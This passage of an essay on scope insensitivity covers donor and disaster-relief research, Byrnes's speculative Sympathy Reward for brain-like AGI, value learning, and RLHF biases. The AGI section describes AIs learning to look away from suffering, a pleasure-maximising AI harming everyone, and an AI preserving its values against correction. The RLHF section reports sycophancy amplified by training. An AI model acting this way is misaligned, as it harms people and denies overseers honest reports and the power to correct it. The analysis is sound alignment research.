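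The decline is also hard to interpret. Large numbers of people kept seeking asylum in Sweden throughout the autumn, so giving did not follow need. But someone who gave 200 kronor in September may have felt in October that they had done their share. The number of people who signed up to give monthly, however, rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January.

Alan Kurdi's photograph is famous because it had such a large effect. Newspapers published other pictures of refugee children over the following year with little apparent result, so a charity should not expect a typical photograph to multiply its income by 56.

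### Competing news and disaster relief

The worst disasters tend to get both more news coverage and more government aid, so it is hard to tell whether coverage increases aid. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) separated coverage from need by studying about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that happened during other big news events, such as the Olympic Games, with those that did not. The Olympics do not change how deadly an earthquake is, but they leave journalists less room to report it. The United States was also less likely to send relief during these events, and Eisensee and Strömberg argue that the lost coverage is the only plausible reason.

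An example with invented figures shows how such a comparison can measure the effect of coverage. Suppose that a disaster has a 30% chance of news coverage in an ordinary week and a 20% chance during the Olympics, and that its chance of receiving US relief falls from 25% to 20%. If the Olympics affect relief only through coverage, the effect of coverage on the chance of relief is

(25 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.5,

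or 50 percentage points. This estimate applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on what else is happening, since a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people will be in the news anyway. It would also be too high if the Olympics distracted the officials who approve relief, and not only the journalists.

*Natural disasters and news media bias*, a 2017 blog post, quotes the finding that disasters which kill or affect more people are more likely to receive both news coverage and relief, so the research does not show that numbers are irrelevant. But the kind of disaster also matters. For every person killed by a volcano, 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage to make news coverage equally likely. Salience explains part of this ratio, because a volcano is sudden and dramatic. But the ratio could not be so large unless the chance of coverage also rose very slowly with the number of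 deaths, since otherwise far fewer deaths would make up for the lack of drama. This is some evidence that people who choose the news neglect numbers, though they may be judging what their audience will watch and not whose lives matter.

Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

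### Recent aid and the number in need

Giving often differs greatly between crises. By May 2025, the crowdfunding organisation GlobalGiving had raised 28 times as much for its Ukraine fund as for its Middle East fund, according to Bond (2025), a British network of development charities. The article attributes the gap to the way Western media report on Palestinians. That may be part of the reason, but the totals are not adjusted for the number of people in need or how long each fund had been collecting. Donors may also have felt closer to Ukrainians, or expected their money to reach people in Ukraine more easily.

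Comparing funding over time avoids some of these problems because it follows the same aid system as need grows. IECAH's *Trends in international humanitarian funding* (2026) reports that funding in 2024 fell back to its 2021 level, although the number of people in need had grown significantly. Private giving fell from $8.3 billion in 2023 to $7 billion in 2024 as the surge of support for Ukraine faded. These figures do not show that growing need caused donors to give less, since donors also have limited budgets and may respond to different crises.

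Private gifts made up only 17% of international humanitarian funding in 2024, so government policy can easily outweigh any change in what individual donors feel. The number of people in Afghanistan who needed food aid rose from about 6.5 million in November 2024 to 9.5 million in December 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. The United States could not respond because it had largely dismantled its aid agency.

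## How a belief-triggered reward in an AI could lose count

When people give more to one child than to a million, researchers have to infer the reason from gifts, ratings and small movements of the face. An AI system's reward is a rule, so we can check whether any term in it grows with the number of people. Steven Byrnes has worked out in some detail how a reward based on beliefs about others might work in the human brain. He hopes to adapt it for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future AI that, unlike today's language models, would learn in much the same way as the brain and be at least as capable.

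### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. The other, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes build directly and that produce rewards and punishments. Through learning, some pattern of activity in the cortex comes to mean "my friend is in pain", but the genes cannot specify that pattern in advance, so they cannot wire it to a punishment. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests how the brain might solve this problem.

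The process starts with crude innate detectors for human faces, voices, movement and touch. When one responds, it turns on a signal that marks the current thought as being about a person.

These detectors work only when someone is present, so Byrnes adds a predictor that learns which thoughts usually accompany the signal. When similar thoughts occur later, the predictor can trigger the signal by itself. Remembering a friend can then produce the same signal as looking at her.

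In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses a spider to explain why a belief has to trigger a real reward or punishment. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the knowledge that one is nearby but out of view. A person might at first fear an unseen spider because it resembles a seen one. But if no punishment ever followed the thought of an unseen spider, the person would learn not to fear it, and could then deal with any spider by closing their eyes. If the thought itself brings the punishment, the fear lasts. Similarly, a friend's suffering would soon stop mattering whenever the friend was out of sight, unless the thought of it could bring a punishment.

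The circuit also has to register how the other person feels. Byrnes thinks the signal turns our attention away from our own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, so the parts of the cortex that represent feelings settle on whatever fits the person we are thinking about. A second predictor, which has learned from our own lives how the idea of being stressed goes with actual stress, then responds to the other person's apparent stress. For example, an employee may tense up at the sight of Zoe, an overbearing boss, because meetings with her go badly, but this second predictor responds to how tense Zoe herself seems.

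This brief reading is much less than everyday empathy. Byrnes explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) that the reading is fast and involuntary, whereas everyday empathy often takes effort and at least a second or two. The reading also need not lead to kindness, because envy and malicious pleasure depend on noticing how someone feels too.

Whether a reaction to another person's feelings leads to kindness depends on whether that person seems to be a friend or an enemy. For a friend, the result is Sympathy Reward. For an enemy, their distress brings a reward and their pleasure a punishment. Arousal then multiplies the result. For example, an employee may like a neighbour and a boss equally, but the boss's displeasure hurts more because more is at stake.

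Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the first predictor, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts, including this circuit, "much more new and speculative". Even if he is wrong about the brain, designers could build an AI this way, so we can still ask what it would do.

### Where the number drops out

We can write the reward from a single thought as

r = c × f × a × p,

where c is 1 if the thought registers as being about a person and 0 if it does not, f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is arousal, and p is how good or bad the person seems to feel. None of these terms counts the people that the thought stands for. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and does not draw this conclusion from it, so both the formula and the missing number are inferences from his description.

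Byrnes's account of how the brain evaluates thoughts also suggests that concern would not keep growing with the number of people. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he uses *valence* for a single number that is positive if a thought is appealing and negative if it is unappealing. His simple model treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The valence of imagining a teddy bear on one's bed, for example, combines one's attitudes to that bear, to teddy bears in general and to things on the bed. An average does not grow with the number of things in it, so ten drowning people at −8 each still average −8. Byrnes also calls the model additive, and if the weights can add up to more than one, ten people might count for more than one person. But each would need a separate place in the thought, and nobody can think about 10,000 people separately at once.

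A reward that counted people would instead add up how each of them feels:

R = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N,

where N is the number of people.

Suppose a flood has stranded a woman on her roof and driven 10,000 other people from their homes. A news report describes the woman in detail but gives only the number of people displaced. An AI can either rescue the woman or find housing for the 10,000. The figures below are invented, and feelings range from −10 to +10. All these people count as friends, so c and f are both 1.

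| | One described woman | 10,000 displaced people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arousal (a) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Apparent feeling before help (p) | −9 | −4 |
| Apparent feeling after help (p) | +5 | +5 |
| Reward from the thought before help | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Reward from the thought after help | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Gain from helping, one thought | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Gain from helping, sum over individuals | 14 | 90,000 |

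An AI that scored one thought at a time would rescue the woman, because that raises its reward about four times as much as housing the 10,000 displaced people. An AI that added up each person's gain would house the 10,000, because their combined gain is about 6,400 times hers, even though each of them in the table is suffering less than half as much as she is.

If the flood had displaced 20,000 people, the sum would double to 180,000, but the gain from the single thought would stay at 2.7 if the AI pictured the crowd in the same way. So the formula alone produces scope insensitivity, not compassion fade. The reward shrinks for a larger group only if the group is less arousing to think about or seems less distressed, as the table assumes.

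A larger number could also make the news more alarming and so raise arousal, a. But to give the 10,000 people their full weight relative to the woman, a would have to reach 8,000, which is 10,000 times its level for her. A person's heart rate can't rise that much, and a designer who copied the brain would probably limit a too.

The number of people could affect the reward in another way, because an AI that learns from reward usually tries to maximise its total over time. If it thought about each of the 10,000 displaced people for one second, it would finish in under three hours, and the rewards would add up. But it would earn a reward for every thought, even if it kept thinking about the same person. After helping, it would earn 15,000 points from 10,000 thoughts about different housed people, and 40,000 from 10,000 thoughts about the same rescued woman.

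A reader's comment on *Social drives 1* pointed out that stage fright seems to grow with the number of people, while compassion does not. Byrnes replied that a speaker can meet the eyes of one audience member after another, whereas news of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from anything the innate detectors respond to. His reply, much of which he later described as low-confidence brainstorming, suggests that people neglect distant crowds because the thought is too abstract, not because the circuit lacks a count. Both explanations could be true. If abstractness is the only problem, enough video of the flood would solve it, but if the reward has no term for number, video would make the AI care more about whoever it was watching.

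### Rewards for looking away

The AI loses 7.2 points for each moment it spends thinking about the stranded woman. It can stop the loss by rescuing her or by changing how it thinks about her. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail, and each changes a term in the formula. A person can ignore the sufferer or stop seeing them as a person, which sets c to 0. They can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, which turns f negative and makes the suffering pleasant to think about. They can treat the sufferer as unimportant, which lowers a, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, which raises p. Byrnes thinks people have a motive to do each of these, because each relieves the discomfort of sympathy.

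Looking away can happen without a deliberate plan. According to the introduction to Byrnes's valence series (2023), the brain tends to drop a thought with negative valence and replace it with another, partly at random. Even a thought about the weather, at 0 points, is better than one at −7.2.

Helping takes longer to raise the AI's total reward. Suppose the AI needs five moments to arrange the rescue and thinks about the woman's distress throughout. It loses 36 points, then has to think about her safe and well for nine moments, at 4 points each, to make up the loss. If it values later rewards less than immediate ones, looking away becomes even more attractive.

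The calculation may be too pessimistic. Byrnes points out that climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater can be appealing even if the climb is unpleasant, because the thought of climbing includes the thought of being warm. A plan to rescue the woman could be appealing from the start for the same reason. This effect is strongest when the plan solves the whole problem. If an AI can house only 100 of the 10,000 people, its thought of succeeding still includes 9,900 homeless people, so a large disaster could give it more reason to look away than a small one.

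It is not certain that people learn to look away because of the reward. In a discussion of how empathy might arise from learned rewards, one participant suggests that they do. Another thinks it more likely that repeated exposure dulls the response, and points out that if people were learning from reward, they would also seek out happy people to share their pleasure. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes accepts that his theory seems to predict something similar, that people should be eager to attribute feelings to anything that would seem happy, but he struggles to think of examples.

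The way the reward works would give an AI the incentive, whatever the explanation for human behaviour. Whether the AI acted on it would depend on how much control it had over its attention. An AI that has to process every report from the flood cannot skip the painful ones, but it might still learn to conclude that the people in them are fine.

### Whether the AI would come to want the total

Byrnes himself gives the best reason to doubt that such an AI would neglect numbers. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he expects Sympathy Reward to create, to a first approximation, an impersonal desire for people, and perhaps animals, to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He worries that this desire would be too powerful. If nothing restrained the desire, the AI might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter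 arranged to feel pleasure. In both cases, the AI would harm people because it cared about the total amount of pleasure.

Such a desire could develop from a reward that does not include a total. In Byrnes's terms, a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Suppose the AI is rewarded for thinking that Ana has recovered, that Ben has found a job, and so on for hundreds of people. These thoughts all share the concept "someone is better off", which also applies to people the AI has never pictured. The AI knows how many of those people there are, so it could compare plans by arithmetic. Byrnes thinks something like this happens in people, and that Sympathy Reward is a large part of why it seems right that no sentient being should suffer.

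But by Byrnes's own account, a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward, which is why he disagrees with Beren Millidge. Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) argues that concern for others arises without a special circuit. A brain that learns to predict its own rewards will represent "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" in similar ways, so some of the value of the first will spill over to the second. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover would not last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but the first bite corrects the mistake. Similarly, if someone else's happiness never brings an actual reward, the brain soon learns to distinguish it from its own happiness.

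We can apply the same test to a desire for totals. Suppose the AI starts by valuing the thought of n rescued people at n points. Each time it has such a thought, it adjusts its estimate V by a tenth of the error:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V).

The AI first values the thought of 10,000 people in new housing at 10,000 points, but the thought brings a reward of only 1.5. After 100 repetitions, the AI's estimate has fallen to about 1.8. Its estimate for the thought of the rescued woman starts at 1 point and rises to about 4.0, because that thought brings a reward of 4. The AI counted correctly at first but has learned to prefer the single rescue.

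After this correction, the AI keeps the general idea that it is good for people to be better off, because thoughts of that kind keep bringing rewards. It loses only the sense that the good grows in proportion to the number of people helped. It might still choose the larger rescue when it considers two plans together. If one plan saves eight people and the other saves only one of those eight, the AI's thought of the second plan can include the seven left behind.

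The calculation also assumes that the circuit responds every time. According to *Valence & Normativity*, the brain's guess about the value of a thought stands unless an innate drive overrides it. A bare figure such as "10,000 displaced" might not register as a thought about people, so the circuit would have nothing to correct. A desire for totals could therefore last longest in an AI that thinks about statistics without picturing anyone. Even there, the desire could still weaken. Byrnes thinks the value of a thought also drifts toward the value of the thoughts that usually follow it, so if the figure regularly leads the AI to picture a vague crowd, the weak reward for that picture will gradually lower the value of the figure.

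Something else could sustain the desire, such as pride in being impartial, or the designers could freeze the AI's evaluations while it still cared about totals. Byrnes argues that if an AI keeps updating its evaluations, new technology will eventually take it into situations where the reward no longer measures what the designers intended. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old evaluations no longer mean what they did. He finds both options hard to accept but leans toward continued updating, which would leave a desire for totals open to correction. But he also expects a capable AI to plan ahead to preserve the values it considers important, so an AI that already cared about totals might protect that concern before it faded.

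Byrnes's prediction is therefore compatible with a reward that does not depend on the number of people. The AI could well develop an impersonal wish for people to be better off, and that wish could be strong enough to be dangerous, but Sympathy Reward alone would not keep it in proportion to how many people there are. If the AI pursued the reward itself, it could get as much by thinking constantly about one blissful friend as by filling the universe with pleasure.

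### Which human causes would carry over

The explanations that psychologists have proposed for people's neglect of numbers would apply to this AI to different degrees.

Judging by feeling applies most directly to the AI, because its reward is a response to how a thought seems. Even if the AI were good at arithmetic, it could correctly report that 10,000 people are 10,000 times as many as one and still gain only 2.7 points from housing them.

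An AI could partly avoid the limits of human attention, because a computer can keep a separate record of every displaced person, which no human mind can do. But these records would not affect a reward that scores one thought at a time, as a close copy of Byrnes's circuit would. For the reward to reflect the number of people, designers would have to apply it to every record and add up the results.

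The AI would be motivated to avoid painful feelings, as people may be, though the evidence for this motive in people is weak. Designers could remove the penalty for thinking about suffering and keep only the reward for thinking about happiness. The AI would then have no reason to avoid thinking about the flood victims, but it would have a reason to spend its time thinking about people who were already happy.

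An AI would get pleasure from giving only if it were designed to. Byrnes notes that people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than they did before they encountered it. He thinks Sympathy Reward explains only the relief, and attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, which comes from being liked or admired. An AI with Sympathy Reward alone would lack that extra pleasure, so a drop in it could not be what made the AI neglect large groups.

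The sense that a gift achieves little in a large disaster would carry over if the AI represented a group as a single thing. Consider again the aid that saves 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Suppose p stands for how the average person in the camp is doing, and rescue improves each survivor's situation by 10 points. In a camp of 11,000, the average rises by

10 × 4,500 ÷ 11,000 = 4.1 points,

but in a camp of 250,000 it rises by only 0.18. The AI would then show psychophysical numbing, without having any particular view about proportions. If it thought only about the people it had saved, the size of the camp would make no difference.

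Designers can mostly decide how distance and group membership affect the reward. Byrnes suggests fixing the friend-or-enemy sign at "friend", which would prevent the AI from enjoying anyone's suffering. He adds that an AI with no capacity for spite might have trouble recognising it in people. Physical distance need not affect the reward, but a similar bias could arise if the AI learned about people by watching large amounts of online video, as Byrnes also suggests. Its predictors would probably work best for the kinds of people who appear often in the videos, and might respond weakly or not at all to people who are rarely filmed.

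### Simulated agents that share hunger

Nobody has built the AI that Byrnes describes, but researchers can use simpler programs to test whether tying one agent's reward to another's welfare makes the first agent helpful. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained simulated agents that had to keep their energy close to an ideal level. Each agent had a *drive*, D, which grew as its energy moved away from that level, and it received a reward whenever D fell.

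The first environment was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had food and could either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy had a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, and only food could restore it. The simulation ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

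Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One knew and cared only about its own energy, and another could also observe the Partner's energy. In a third, the Partner's drive was part of the Possessor's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling.

Uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food to the Partner, whether or not they could see it starving. Coupled Possessors learned to keep the Partner alive. Those that could not observe the Partner passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while those that could observe it passed food more often when its energy was low.

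Helping took more work in the second environment. The Partner was trapped at one end of a row of five positions, with the food at the other end, so the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, two agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. In both environments, agents learned to help only if their drives were coupled.

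In these experiments, the program gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level, but people have to infer how others feel. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to the Partner's expression. This resembles Byrnes's second predictor, which learns from one's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, over 20 runs.

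| Possessor | Learned to decode expressions | Did not learn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observes the decoded state | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the decoded state | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so Possessors that only observed gave almost no help. Coupling to an unreliable estimate was still much better than no coupling, which Yoshida and Man had not expected. The averages for coupled Possessors that did not learn to decode are imprecise, with margins of error of about 800 steps.

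These results support the basic idea behind Sympathy Reward, that an agent that knows about another's need won't help unless the need also affects its reward. But unlike Byrnes's agents, the simulated agents were coupled to the Partner's hunger whatever they paid attention to, so they could not escape it by thinking about something else. The Partner was also always a real part of the simulation rather than someone the agent imagined.

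Every environment had exactly two agents, so the number of others never varied. To add more, a designer would have to decide how to combine their drives. Suppose ten Partners each have a drive of 1. If the Possessor's drive includes half their sum, they add 5 to it, and fully feeding one of them lowers it by 0.5, the same as with a single Partner. If it includes half their average, they add only 0.5, the same as one hungry Partner would, and fully feeding one of them lowers it by 0.05. A designer might choose the average as the safer option, because with a large enough group the sum would make the Possessor's own hunger almost irrelevant, and it might starve. But that choice would also make the agent indifferent to how many others were hungry.

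## Learning values from human choices that neglect numbers

A system that learns what people care about from their choices must somehow determine whether people who neglected numbers meant to do so. This problem arises even though value learning seems to spare designers the choice between a sum and an average.

### The noisy-choice model

Researchers call the search for a reward function that would explain people's choices *inverse reinforcement learning*. People are not perfectly consistent, so most methods assume that they usually, but not always, choose what they value more. In the standard model, the probability of choosing option a rises with the exponential of its value:

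P(a) = exp(βV(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(βV) over all the options),

where V is value and β measures how consistent people are. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they always take the best option. With two options, the formula becomes

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(V(a) − V(b)))).

Developers use this pairwise form to train language models on human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the formula fits the raters' choices. The language model then learns to give answers that score highly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix β at one value for every rater and comparison, as if all mistakes were random.

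Suppose donors can save either one child, whom an appeal describes, or eight other children, whom it does not, at the same cost. If 60% choose the one child and β is 1, the formula gives

V(one) − V(eight) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41.

The system assigns more value to one child than to eight. If each life added one unit of value, only about one donor in 1,100 would have chosen the single child. Lowering β makes the predicted choices more random, but it cannot explain why most donors chose the single child, because even donors choosing at random would do so only half the time.

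A good fit to a person's choices does not show that the noisy-choice model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can explain any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The values it infers may therefore differ from the person's own.

The 60% is invented, and the large replications suggest that real donors have no such preference on average. A system that treated the offers in Majumder and colleagues' study as the donors' values would learn that saving eight children is worth about the same as saving one. That would still be a serious mistake if they, on reflection, think eight lives matter more.

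### Adding a term for vividness

The obvious repair is to let the description influence the choice separately from value. Let D be the difference in value, V(one) − V(eight), and let s be the extra pull of the description. With β still at 1,

P(one) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(D + s))).

The donors' choices tell us only that D + s = 0.41. Many different pairs of numbers satisfy that, including these:

| How value depends on number | D | s | Donors choosing the described child | Better rescue if nobody is described |
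|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One child is worth more than eight | 0.41 | 0 | 60% | The one |
| Number makes no difference | 0 | 0.41 | 60% | Either |
| Logarithmic, log₂(n + 1) | −2.17 | 2.58 | 60% | The eight |
| Linear | −7 | 7.41 | 60% | The eight |

Data from a million more donors facing the same choice would only make the 60% estimate more precise. To separate the two terms, researchers have to vary the description. For example, they could ask the same donors to choose between one child and eight when the appeal describes none of the children. If 10% now choose the one child, D is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20, and s must be 2.60.

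This experiment measures how much the description affects donors' choices, but not whether it should. Perhaps the description distracted donors from the other children. Or perhaps they believe they owe more to someone they know about, in which case the 2.60 reflects their values. Donors of either kind would make the same choices in both experiments.

### Why choices alone cannot settle it

The same difficulty arises with any human behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a person as a reward function, which describes what they value, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour, errors included. They proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. We could suppose that the donors are perfectly rational and their choices show exactly what they value,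 that they value nothing and act from habit, or that they want children to die but are extremely bad at bringing it about.

Observing the person more would not rule out any of these explanations, because the proof already assumes that the system can predict what the person would do in every situation. An AI that picks the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

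When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanation that the person values exactly what they do adds only a few lines to that program. A realistic explanation adds more, because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the first explanation, even though it is uninformative.

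Preferring simpler explanations also does not rule out that a person's values are the opposite of what their choices suggest. If we reverse both the values and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of the values it is given, the behaviour stays the same. The program that models the person grows only by the instructions for the two reversals.

The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a weaker step in the argument, because program length depends on the programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim only as a conjecture. Their evidence is that people's judgments of what is irrational vary between cultures and even within one person. In a 1974 study, some participants changed their minds about a puzzle over risky choices after hearing an argument for the other answer. If such judgments depend on who makes them and when, a short rule is unlikely to derive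 them from behaviour.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a system has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. With that table alone, it can only imitate the person perfectly, including their mistakes. To act better than the person, it also needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and more accurate predictions don't provide that information.

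People infer each other's values all the time, so the task isn't hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. For example, nobody seriously believes that donors want children to die. But these assumptions help less with how much the number of people should matter. A utilitarian would choose the last row of the table, and a follower of Taurek might choose the second. They could agree that the description misled the donors and still disagree about what the donors would have chosen without it.

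### Assuming a model of the error, or learning one

The most direct response is to assume that people make a particular kind of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. In its model, people multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1 ÷ (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Someone may therefore choose a nearby doughnut shop over a vegetarian café further on, even if they value the café more. In one example, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The noisy-choice model inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with temptation gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café.

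Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain a similar trip, after showing them two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café. People rated explanations based on temptation most plausible. This supports the method in cases where everyone recognises the error, as with a smoker who wants to quit. Applied to donors, the method would treat s as a distortion of attention and set it to zero when inferring their values. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) comes closer to this case, because it estimates people's biases by modelling what they attend to.

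Assuming the wrong error can make matters worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early and works late into the night but still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A system that assumes the student is impatient might infer that they enjoy writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

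*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny mistake in the model of how a person chooses can produce a huge error in the inferred values. The proof relies on a contrived example, with mistakes placed at exactly the actions the system observed. Under a smoothness condition, the error in the values is at most proportional to the mistake in the model. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it. Someone who becomes less willing to help as more people need help could violate that condition, so this limit may not apply where compassion fade occurs.

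*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about the goal. Values learned from them work in new situations about as well as the people themselves would. That is adequate for many tasks, but not when people would do badly because they neglect numbers.

People's errors can even help a system learn what they value, if the system models those errors correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a case in which two rewards lie beside a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer, whereas an over-optimistic person reveals their preference by heading for the larger reward.

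Shah and colleagues tried to learn the error from data instead of assuming it. They simulated 12 kinds of person moving around a grid, including impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and inferred what each valued. The table shows how much of the available reward a planner earned by acting on the inferred values.

| What the system assumed about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
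|---|---:|
| Always chooses the best option | 67% |
| Follows the noisy-choice model | 80% |
| Has an unknown error, but some of their values are known | 90% |
| Has an unknown error, but is close to rational | 86% |
| Has an unknown error, with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without some outside information about values or rationality, the system learned almost nothing useful. For a simulated person who made no errors, the system earned about 87% of the reward with the flexible method, compared with 98% when it used an exact model of how that person planned.

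*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the approach with known values by training a system to infer values directly from behaviour, on tasks where someone can label the right answer. This could work well for a robot fetching cups. For donations, someone would have to label how much eight lives are worth compared with one, which is what the system was meant to find out.

A third approach looks for choices in which people correct themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer values from someone whose choices improve with experience, whereas earlier methods assumed that a person's way of choosing stayed fixed. If a donor regularly switches from helping the one child to helping the eight after a few decisions, the direction of the change is evidence of what they were aiming for.

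But teaching people about a bias can change their choices without improving them. When Small and colleagues did this, gifts to Rokia fell, but gifts for the millions in need did not clearly rise. A system that treated the new choices as a correction would infer that people care less about Rokia than they had seemed to, not that they care more about the millions.

### What rating data pass on to language models

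Recent work shows that systematic errors in ratings carry over to the language models trained on them, though most of it concerns errors other than neglecting numbers. The clearest account is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. To measure the raters' bias, Shapira and colleagues use pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They then average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. For a single pair, this is the same calculation that gave 0.41 for the donors.

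Because the measure averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters compare advice to save the one child with advice to save the eight. In nine pairs, 60% prefer the advice to save the one, and in a tenth, only 1% do. The average is

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) ÷ 10 = −0.09,

so the reward model would slightly favour saving the eight, although most raters favoured the one in nine pairs out of ten.

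Training can then enlarge a small bias. In the simplest case, a language model starts out recommending each rescue half the time, and the reward model scores rescuing the one child 0.41 higher. After training, the log-odds of recommending that rescue equal 0.41 multiplied by the strength of the training. At a strength of 1, the language model recommends rescuing the one child 60% of the time, the same rate as the donors. The rate rises to 88% at a strength of 5 and 98% at a strength of 10.

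Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of questions. When a program generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The same mechanism would apply to vivid cases if raters prefer them.

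Reward models pick up superficial preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models used to judge answers chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%, and traced such biases to imbalances in the training data. An answer that tells one child's story could be favored in the same way, but the study did not test this. Bias can also come from sources other than ratings. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* attributes models' strong preference for inaction to later training, whereas Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also consider the text that models first learn from.

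Some ratings may not express values at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two public datasets and found a person who had rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Such errors did not cancel out. When rating how harmful requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a further problem, changes in the raters' condition as they work.

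Horter and colleagues list scope insensitivity among the biases that can distort ratings, and they tried to correct such errors during training. A language model judges how likely each human choice is to reflect a bias, and the system gives suspect choices a lower β, so they count for less. The researchers built a test from questions with known answers and made the biased answer the preferred one three times out of four. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 2% of the time after training in the usual way, and 67.6% of the time after training with the correction.

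The correction depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers designed the biased choices rather than collecting them from real raters.

We can apply the same idea to the donors by treating the weights as simple counts. If a choice of the described child counts for 0.1 and a choice of the eight counts for 1, the 60% who chose the child count as 6 and the 40% who chose the eight still count as 40. The inferred difference becomes ln(6 ÷ 40), or −1.90, in favour of the eight. But the result changed only because the judge regarded choosing the one child as a bias. The questions in Horter and colleagues' test had correct answers against which to check the judge, but a follower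 of Taurek would deny that the choice between one child and eight has a correct answer.

### Data that would help

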